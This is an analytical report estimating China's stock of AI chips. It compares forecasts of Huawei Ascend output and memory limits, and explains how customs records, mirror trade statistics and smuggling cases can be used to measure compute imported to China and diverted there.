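Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, concluded that memory would limit Huawei's production of Ascend chips. They projected that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have capacity for at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If SMIC allocated 20,000 of those to Huawei and each yielded 14 good dies, a year's output would be 3.4 million dies, enough for 1.7 million Ascend 910C chips before packaging losses. But they expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips at eight stacks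 each.

According to one estimate, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every die, but only 300,000 without foreign HBM. An analyst who counted only wafers could therefore overestimate production by a factor of more than ten.

### Foreign dies and stockpiled memory

Counting the output of Chinese factories would also have missed many of the dies in Huawei's chips. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, in violation of export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo.

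The two figures are consistent. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which have room for 4 million dies. If 2.9 million of those dies are good, the yield is about 73%, which is plausible for TSMC.

Those dies could have supplied every Ascend chip shipped over the next two years. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. With one die in each older 910B and two in each 910C, those shipments needed about 2 million dies. SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so some dies were presumably waiting for memory. An estimate based on SMIC's output can therefore be too low, because it omits the TSMC dies, or too high, because it includes SMIC dies that never became chips.

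Chinese firms also stockpiled memory. Samsung alone shipped 11.4 million HBM stacks to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and the date they took full effect. Patel and colleagues put the total from all suppliers at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate of what Huawei had left at the start of 2026 can be reconstructed from its stated assumptions:

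- Huawei's stock: 13 million stacks × 80% × 16 gigabytes = 166 million gigabytes
- Already used: (300,000 910Bs × 64 + 610,000 910Cs × 128) ÷ 80% packaging yield = 122 million gigabytes
- Left over: about 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses

The result is sensitive to its inputs because it is a small difference between two large numbers. The remainder would make 150,000 chips if Huawei got 70% of the stockpile and 410,000 if it got 90%. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because it assumes that smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025.

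### Three estimates of Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 chip production by adding up chips by the source of their memory. It expects the company to make 1.5 million Ascends, or 880,000 H100e.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
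| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in the same year, or 23 million H100e. Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. With only Chinese HBM, its share would be about 1% or less through 2028.

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), offers two scenarios.

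| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only | Not given |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

McGuire calls 800,000 chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, but Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 about three months earlier. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with a 2025 estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. That range is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026, so he may have confused the two years. His high scenario is therefore the better match for 2025.

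McGuire's percentages also make his estimates look closer to Epoch AI's than they are. His high scenario has a third more Ascends in 2026, but the share is still 4% because he also assumes that Nvidia makes more chips, 6.75 million. For a Chinese national total, only Huawei's absolute output matters.

Patel et al. and Epoch AI nearly agree about Chinese HBM. Patel et al.'s forecast implies 32 to 38 million gigabytes for all Chinese chip designers in 2026. Epoch AI's 240,000 Ascend 950DTs would hold 23 million gigabytes, and it assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output, which implies a total of about 31 million. They disagree about the other 1.26 million chips.

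Patel and colleagues expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. But Huawei designed the 950PR to use slower memory for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. Epoch AI takes its figure of 750,000 from a press report of Huawei's plans, so half of Epoch AI's total depends on Huawei meeting a target.

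The estimate of smuggled memory is even more speculative. Epoch AI inferred the amount from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues thought this channel had closed.

The estimate also depends on when CXMT expands. SemiAnalysis expects the company's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of 2026, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

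McGuire does not model memory supply for either scenario. Epoch AI's estimate is the best of the three for 2026 because it is the most recent and includes the 950PR, but the chip counts behind it are much less certain than those for Nvidia.

Revenue offers a rough check on these counts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expected $12 billion in 2026. Dividing that revenue by 800,000 chips for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026 gives about $9,400 and $8,000 per chip, close to the $8,500 that Cambricon charged in 2025. The US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips for 2025 would imply $37,500 per chip, more than Nvidia charged for an H100, so that estimate is almost certainly too low unless it left out chips with foreign parts.

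Estimates for past years have also changed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a report of 200,000 910Bs in 2024, while its current database lists about 400,000 for that year.

### ChinaTalk's total

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds all these channels together and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e.

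| Channel | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The headline number is often too large for the question being asked, because more than a third of it is chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ChinaTalk calls these "the mother of all uncertainties". Without them, the national total is about 1.8 million H100e.

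The H20 is the largest item among legal purchases, at 1.5 million chips, or 224,000 H100e. The H800 adds 116,000 H100e, the A800 38,000 and two AMD chips 22,000. The least certain item is Nvidia's A100, which Chinese customers could buy freely until October 2022. Nvidia sold the same model worldwide, so the buyer's country can't be identified from the model name, and Epoch AI estimates only that China took between 10% and 20% of sales. ChinaTalk uses a figure of 197,789 chips, which is far more precise than the evidence supports. But each A100 equals only about 0.32 H100e, so the total is 62,000 H100e. Doubling the number of A100s would raise the national total by just 3%.

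Huawei supplies 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e in Chinese chips. The rest comes from nine smaller designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head with 70,500. ChinaTalk counts 170,000 Cambricon chips, while Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 135,000. Later sales might explain part of the difference.

ChinaTalk's overall range is too wide for its stated confidence. Its limits, 1.75 million and 4.8 million, are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, but an error about H20 sales has little to do with one about rented chips in Malaysia. If the errors are independent, the range for chips inside China is roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e. Smuggling accounts for most of the upper half of that range.

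### The H200 forecast and what arrived

ChinaTalk left out Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, because deliveries to China had not begun. Washington had eased its licensing policy for the chip in January 2026. Erich Grunewald, who also co-wrote an estimate of chip smuggling, forecast that in 2026 China would acquire computing capacity equal to about 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal H200 imports to provide about 60% of this capacity and Chinese-made Ascends about 25%. At 2.5 H100e per B300, his central forecast equals about 800,000 H100e, including about 480,000 legally imported H200s.

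The imports fell far short. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported the first shipments only in late August. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices for Hopper chips, that would be about 94,000 H200s (range 80,000 to 109,000). Reuters' sources said several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Washington had approved ten buyers, so those deliveries are consistent with the estimate from Nvidia's sales.

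Grunewald's estimate for Huawei was too low. His 25% amounts to 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's 880,000. Adding Epoch AI's figure to the 94,000 H200s gives 974,000 H100e, or about 390,000 B300s, which is well inside his interval. His forecast of the total may therefore turn out fairly good, even though he got the mix of chips wrong. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) likewise expected Chinese products to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market in 2026.

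This conclusion depends on whether chips stored in Hong Kong count as Chinese. Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage there because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. If those chips count, Grunewald's H200 forecast was too low, and ChinaTalk's national total would rise by a third.

Nvidia's accounts neither confirm nor rule out the report of 600,000 H200s. At the same prices, that many would cost about $15 billion, six times the reported Chinese sales. Nvidia might still own many of the chips or have booked them as sales to another country, or the report might be wrong. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, Hong Kong lacks the power to run them. In an emergency halt, these chips would need to stay in storage.

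Company forecasts were no more accurate than outside ones. In August, Nvidia assumed it would have no data center compute revenue from China for the quarter, but it went on to sell $2.4 billion of chips there in that period.

### Failed and retired chips

ChinaTalk adds up sales without deducting chips that have burned out, which inflates its total. Epoch AI suggests that a typical AI chip lasts between three and six years. If chips last three years, all the A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought legally would be out of service by the end of 2026. Together with the AMD chips of the A100's generation, they account for 218,000 H100e, or 12% of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. If chips last six years, almost all of these would still be working then.

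The longer life is more likely in China. Owners usually retire old chips to free space and power for better ones, which Chinese companies have had trouble buying. Epoch AI assumed that even CoreWeave, in the United States, would retire no chips in 2026, because customers still wanted older ones. Repairs could be harder in China, though, since Nvidia does not service large clusters of smuggled chips.

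An estimate must subtract failed chips separately. If a fraction f of chips fails beyond repair each year, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t. An assumed failure rate of 5% a year would leave 86% after three years. Failures reduce the total only modestly while sales are growing quickly, because most of the chips are new, but the reduction would be larger if the supply of new chips stopped.

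A retired chip that still works stays in the national total, but it could be in a warehouse or with a second owner, and the original seller's accounts would not show which.

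## Tracing imports in customs records

Customs records complement company accounts because they show which country the hardware entered, regardless of who bought it. For example, trade statistics count the hardware in Oracle's Johor cluster as a Malaysian import, as a national total requires. Most AI chips cross at least one border because TSMC makes nearly all the leading designs in Taiwan, and each crossing should leave a record in both the exporting and importing countries.

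### What a record contains

A company that moves goods across a border declares their type, value, quantity or weight, and origin or destination. Governments add up these declarations and publish monthly totals without company names. According to the website AI Analytics, each record in the US data gives the value and quantity of goods for a ten-digit product code, partner country, port and month. The partner is the country of origin for imports and the destination for exports.

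The first six digits of the product code are the HS code, which classifies traded products in the international customs system. Almost every country uses the same six digits, so analysts can compare records across borders. AI hardware can fall under several of these codes.

| HS code | Official category | AI hardware | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers sold without a screen |
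| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some accelerator cards and servers | Adapters and other add-on units |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Boards carrying AI chips | Motherboards, memory modules, laptop cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Loose AI chips | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

None of these codes isolates AI chips, because the system classifies goods by form and function, not speed. The Federal Reserve (2026) publishes a monthly series of world "AI-related imports" based on such codes, which begins in January 2022 at 24.15, presumably in billions of dollars. Nvidia's data center business was then earning only about $1.1 billion a month, so nearly all of those imports must have been ordinary computers and parts.

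Import records for loose chips are a poor guide to where AI compute is. The United States reports only 3% of the world's chip imports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), although most AI chips end up there. The AI chips arrive inside servers or on boards, which importers declare under the customs codes for computers.

Choosing the wrong customs code for computers can cause a large undercount. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses code 8471.80 to represent servers and finds world imports of $35 billion in 2023. In the first half of 2026, the United States alone imported $143.2 billion of "computer processing units", the description of code 8471.50, according to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026). Rapid growth explains part of the difference, but an analyst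 who used only 8471.80 would probably miss most servers.

American customs officers may have better data than the government publishes. Hsiao reports that a 25% duty introduced in January 2026 applies to a narrow range of advanced chips and exempts anything imported for American data centers. To apply that rule, officers presumably need to know which shipments contain these chips and what the importer will use them for.

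### Separating AI servers from ordinary computers

Price is the most useful clue. A server with eight H100s costs very roughly $300,000, while an ordinary server might cost $8,000. If a country's records give the number of units and their total value, an analyst can estimate the share of AI servers from the average:

AI share of units = (average value − ordinary price) ÷ (AI server price − ordinary price)

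Suppose a country imports 10,000 servers for $400 million, an average of $40,000 each. If ordinary servers cost $8,000 and AI servers cost $300,000, the AI share of units is (40,000 − 8,000) ÷ (300,000 − 8,000), or 11%. That is about 1,100 AI servers, which contain about 8,800 chips at eight per server and account for over 80% of the import value. If ordinary servers cost $15,000 instead, the estimate drops to about 7,000 chips.

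Value per unit is unreliable when the size of a unit varies. Nvidia now sells racks of 72 Blackwell chips, and a customs form might list a rack as a single unit. Value per kilogram avoids this problem.

| Product | Price | Weight | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | $300,000 | 130 kg | $2,300 |
| Rack with 72 Blackwell chips | $3 million | 1,360 kg | $2,200 |
| Ordinary server | $8,000 | 25 kg | $320 |
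| Laptop | $700 | 2 kg | $350 |

The rack costs ten times as much as the H100 server, but the two are worth about the same per kilogram, roughly seven times as much as ordinary computers. Value per kilogram is a less reliable way to identify AI hardware under customs code 8473.30, which covers computer parts, because a box of memory modules can also be worth thousands of dollars per kilogram. A rise in memory prices would also make ordinary servers harder to distinguish from AI servers by this measure.

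These tests only work if companies declare their goods honestly. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 server units declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The officers valued them at 52.9 million ringgit in total, or roughly US$180,000 each. In October they intercepted another shipment, falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that it contained 30 servers, or about $400,000 each. Servers this expensive would stand out in any data set if their true value were declared, but a smuggler who misstates the product can also misstate its value.

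Timing and origin can help identify AI servers in customs records. Imports of these servers should rise after a new chip goes on sale, and they should come from the few places where contract manufacturers build them, chiefly Taiwan and Mexico. But origin is a legal category that governments can redefine. *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus* (Lee, 2026) reports that the United States is pressing Mexico to tighten its rules of origin for AI hardware so that factories there use fewer parts from outside North America. Such a change could alter the recorded origin of servers even if their route stayed the same.

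### The AI Chip Imports explorer

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, is the broadest attempt to turn these records into national shares. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the explorer combines global customs data with data on domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries.

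Any estimate of this kind has to deal with re-exports, because one chip can appear in several countries' imports. Suppose that Taiwan ships boards with 100,000 AI chips to Mexico for $3 billion, and that Mexican factories put 95,000 of the chips into servers and send them to the United States for $3.6 billion. Adding up imports gives 195,000 chips, almost twice as many as exist. Subtracting each country's exports from its imports gives the right answer:

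- Mexico: 100,000 − 95,000 = 5,000 chips
- United States: 95,000 − 0 = 95,000 chips

The same subtraction in dollars gives Mexico minus $0.6 billion, because assembly added value. An analyst therefore has to convert dollars to chips before subtracting, using different prices for boards and finished servers. An error in either price assigns some chips to the wrong country.

Domestic production matters most for China, where ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designs make up about half of the compute. A count based on imports alone would miss every chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese data center, because those chips never pass through customs. Trade data therefore offer no independent check on this part of the total, and the explorer's figures for it can be no more accurate than the uncertain estimates of Huawei's output.

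The 10% share is plausible given other evidence. Epoch AI's earlier work on smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that was 10% of the world total, the world had about 20 million. Jensen Huang's figures for Nvidia's shipments outside China in late 2025 convert to 11.5 million H100e, and chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, together with Nvidia's later sales, could account for most of the rest.

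Smuggling could still shift the result noticeably. If a dealer declares servers as imports to Malaysia and then secretly sends them to China, they stay in Malaysia's statistics unless an analyst reassigns them. Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of a world total of 20 million. That amount would hardly change the American lead, but it is a large part of China's share.

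### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

Mirror statistics compare the exports one country records with the imports its partner records. They may reveal some diversion, which is the sending of chips to a buyer or country other than the declared one in breach of export rules. Juniewicz applied the method to servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

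Smuggling could make China's recorded chip imports exceed the exports its trading partners record. A seller in Malaysia who breaks American export rules has good reason to hide the shipment, while the Chinese buyer often has no reason to lie to Chinese customs. But if the Chinese government restricts foreign chips, as it did with the H200, buyers will start hiding them too, and the gap could shrink while smuggling continues.

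The servers that Malaysia seized were valued at $180,000 to $400,000 each. At those prices, the $3.2 billion would buy 8,000 to 18,000 servers, or 64,000 to 142,000 chips, assuming eight chips per server. If the chips were H100s, they would account for 10–20% of Epoch AI's median estimate of total smuggling.

Gaps between trading partners are common, however, and have many innocent causes.

| Explanation | How it could create the gap | What would rule it out |
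|---|---|---|
| Freight costs | China includes freight and insurance in import values, and Malaysia leaves them out of export values | A gap far larger than the usual 10% or less |
| Delays | Servers leave in December and arrive in January | A gap that remains after shifting one series by a month or two |
| Third countries | Malaysia records an export to Singapore or Hong Kong, and China records Malaysia as the origin | Malaysian server exports to those places that are too small to fill the gap |
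| Different codes | Malaysia records parts, and China records servers | A gap that remains after adding up all the computer codes on both sides |
| Free zones | Servers pass through a Malaysian free-trade zone without entering its export statistics | Free-zone or airline records that show no such traffic |
| Ordinary servers | The unrecorded exports contained no restricted chips | Chinese import values per unit or kilogram typical of AI servers |

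Freight can be dismissed because 10% of $0.6 billion is only $60 million, and delays are also too small to matter much over two years. The third-country explanation is much more serious because Malaysia has its own server industry. China's import records would correctly list a server built in Johor and sold through a Singapore trader as Malaysian. The sale might still be illegal, so explaining the numbers this way doesn't show that the sellers acted lawfully.

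A change in Malaysian law can also help show whether the gap comes from concealment or from differences in recording. In June 2025, Malaysia did not yet treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* (2025). It introduced a permit requirement for American AI chips the following month. Before then, exporters had less reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs. Concealment is therefore the more likely cause if the gap widened soon after the rule took effect, while differences in recording seem more likely if it was just as wide in 2024.

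A sixfold difference between trading partners' records for such a sensitive product makes some diversion likely, but the $3.2 billion gap is a poor measure of how much. Legitimate trade could account for much of it, and the comparison misses any shipment that both sides recorded as something else, such as a server declared as "electric components" at both export and import.

### Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia in 2025

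Records from one step earlier in the supply chain also point to Malaysia, though less clearly. Taiwan exported $1.874 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% on the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The April figure was $2.74 billion, and the first four months came to $6.45 billion, compared with $4.877 billion in all of 2024. These later numbers come from TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which relays them from a post on X. TrendForce puts the March figure at $2.401 billion, and a revision or a different choice of codes might explain the difference.

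TrendForce calls these shipments GPU imports, which is more specific than the data support. Tom's Hardware points out that Taiwan's public trade database shows only the four-digit heading 8471, which covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive servers. Still, monthly imports grew from an average of about $0.4 billion in 2024 to $2.74 billion, and most of that increase was probably AI servers, since a sudden demand for laptops is an unlikely explanation.

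Whether the chips stayed in Malaysia is harder to determine. The country had about 1.3 gigawatts of data center capacity in mid-2025 and another 3 gigawatts under development, according to The Diplomat. If the whole $6.45 billion paid for eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, Malaysia received 172,000 chips. At about 1.3 kilowatts per chip and a PUE of 1.3, they would need roughly 290 megawatts, which is less than a quarter of the existing capacity and about a tenth of the capacity under development. Malaysia could therefore have housed all the chips, but this doesn't prove that they stayed there.

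Server assembly is another legitimate use. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has made server racks in Johor since 2023. It also reports that Super Micro, an American server maker, began shipping from a plant there in late 2024 that can make up to 5,000 racks a month. But factories that assemble servers should mainly import parts. Taiwan's exports of computer parts to Malaysia quadrupled in the year to March 2025 but reached only $61 million, about 3% of the value of its exports of complete computers there. Unless the factories imported half-finished servers under heading 8471, assembly explains little of the jump.

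Buyers may also have been rushing to import chips before a US cap on chip exports to Malaysia, which was due to take effect in May 2025. The US withdrew the rule that month. The surge in March and April fits this explanation well, but it also fits smugglers rushing to beat the same deadline.

The Malaysia–China gap is much smaller than Taiwan's computer shipments to Malaysia, which totaled $11.3 billion between January 2024 and April 2025. Even if the entire $3.2 billion gap consisted of diverted Taiwanese servers, it would equal only 28% of those shipments, and a smaller share once the rest of 2025 is added. Treating the whole surge in shipments as smuggling would therefore greatly overstate China's compute.

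### Individual shipments and purchase notices

Data vendors sell records of individual shipments for some countries, including India and Vietnam. Unlike published totals, these records can name the sender and receiver and describe the goods, so an analyst can search for "H100" and follow a company's purchases and sales. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigation group AEOW/INPACT, used export data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. One route ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to a company called Etron in Vietnam, then to a company of the same name in Suzhou.

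In a larger search, C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is close to the price of one eight-chip server. At Epoch AI's prices for Hopper chips, they would have contained between 450 and 610 chips.

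C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers were companies without credentials that bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. The average price was about $30,000 per chip, at the top of Epoch AI's range for Hopper chips. If most of the chips were H100s, the buyers paid little extra for smuggled goods.

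These counts are far too small to serve as national estimates. The 50 shipments equal 0.4% of the gap between Malaysian and Chinese records. C4ADS states that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips named in the documents, and its purchase records cover about six months. Careful smugglers leave chip names such as "H100" off forms, and private companies such as ByteDance, unlike public universities, don't publish tenders. The 56 chips can't be scaled up to a national estimate because nobody knows what fraction of purchases such a search detects.

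Purchase notices are valuable because they name the institution that will have the chips. In an emergency halt, knowing which universities have 56 chips is more useful than knowing only that thousands are somewhere in China. But the chips at these universities are among the least worrying, because a university with a handful of H100s can't train a leading model.

### From a border to a building

Customs data rarely show where imported hardware is installed. Published totals may give the port of entry, but a server that clears customs in Shanghai can end up in Inner Mongolia. Even shipment records usually name a trader or freight company as the receiver. C4ADS cites $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports by Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian company, but import records can't show where those machines are now.

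Hong Kong is a particular problem because it reports its trade separately from mainland China, as the American Enterprise Institute notes. Counting only the mainland's imports leaves out any H200s stored in Hong Kong. Adding Hong Kong's imports to the mainland's double-counts any chips later shipped between the two, unless the analyst subtracts those shipments.

It is also hard to tell from customs records who owns or uses the chips, because the importer may be a leasing firm or a landlord rather than the company that uses them. The records also don't show whether a server runs all day or is still in its crate. During a halt, inspectors could start with the importers' names, if customs agencies agreed to share them, and ask where each delivery went. They would have no import declarations for Huawei chips made and installed in China.

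## Estimating smuggled chips

Analysts use court cases, news investigations and sellers' advertisements to estimate how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China, because company accounts and customs records don't show the number. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt, estimates a total of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all AI compute in China.

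Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggled chips both at diversion, when they leave legal channels outside China, and at resale, when someone sells them to users inside the country. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should agree.

### Diversion: from alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and news reports in which chips allegedly went to China or disappeared. It left out attempts known to have failed. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes one such attempt, in which three people allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million but a company's compliance controls stopped the purchase.

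| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Singapore fraud case (two entries) | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Eight smaller cases | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The rows are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. Two cases account for almost 90% of the compute. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors gave a value of $2.5 billion but no chip count. Epoch AI estimated 80,000 chips, which implies a price of about $31,000 each. It assumed that half were B200s, a Blackwell model with about 2.5 H100e of compute per chip.

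To get from these cases to a national figure, Epoch AI discounts them for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scales them up for smuggling that nobody noticed:

total = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share detected

It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reports, with a median of 80%. The midpoints give:

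- Super Micro: 141,000 × 75% = 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 50% = 55,500
- All other cases: 30,000
- Sum after the general discount: about 191,000 × 80% = 153,000 H100e

The result depends mostly on the share detected, for which Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%.

| Share detected | Total without discounts | Total with discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
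| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gives a somewhat lower median for diversion, 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its discount on the cases must have been slightly larger than the one implied by these midpoints.

The table includes both 60% and 80% because Epoch AI's study gives the detection range as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. The note's median is 24.5%, which equals √(10% × 60%), as it would for a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail. That suggests the model used 60%. But the top of the diversion interval is nine times the bottom, which is easier to get from a range of 10–80%. The choice affects only the low end of the estimate.

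### Borrowed detection rates

Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier deals from the records, while a drug seizure reveals much less about past shipments.

The true rate is probably lower. Tax authorities receive returns from most of the people they need to check, but chip smugglers inside China don't have to file anything with the US government. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, reported that the US agency enforcing export controls had six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a bilateral agreement reportedly limit what the agency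 can investigate inside China.

The rate could also be higher, because the calculation depends on the share of chips detected, not the share of schemes. Suppose 100 schemes move 1,000 chips each and one moves 100,000. If investigators catch only the largest, they have found 1% of the schemes but half the chips. Large schemes involve more suppliers, auditors and warehouses, so they are probably easier to notice.

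Detection also takes time. Gerut quotes a lawyer who says most export-control investigations take years to develop, so the cases public in April 2026 could not have included everything investigators will eventually find. In the fall of 2026, for example, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the alleged conduct dates from 2023 and 2024 and that one order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips at eight per server.

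If these were H100s, an analyst who kept the detection rate at 25% would add 8,500 × 80% ÷ 25%, or about 27,000 H100e, to the national total. That would be a mistake if the original 25% already allowed for investigations still in progress, in which case the new charges should raise the detection rate and leave the total unchanged.

The 25% detection rate is, for now, little more than a reasonable guess. Researchers could in principle test it directly by recording the serial numbers of a representative sample of smuggled chips inside China and calculating the share that match known cases, but nobody seems to have published such a sample. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China between April and July 2025, many in Super Micro servers, but Epoch AI could not tell how many came from the scheme in the indictment.

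### Resale: vendors times volume

The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China by the average number of chips each sells in a year. It relies on sales within China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors advertise openly, so it doesn't require an estimate of the detection rate for diversion.

Epoch AI took most of its inputs from Grunewald and Fist. They started with a Wall Street Journal report of about 70 distributors in July 2024 and assumed the true number could be anywhere from about half to double that, or 38 to 150. They assumed the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. If both ranges are lognormal, their medians are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor a year, which gives a central estimate of around 120,000 chips for 2024.

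The volume per vendor is a weak basis for the estimate. Grunewald and Fist collected news reports that suggested an average of about 200 chips per vendor a year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips. They allowed for much higher sales because journalists had found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because larger operations might have escaped notice. Both reasons are sensible, but most of the estimated volume therefore depends on a handful of large deals.

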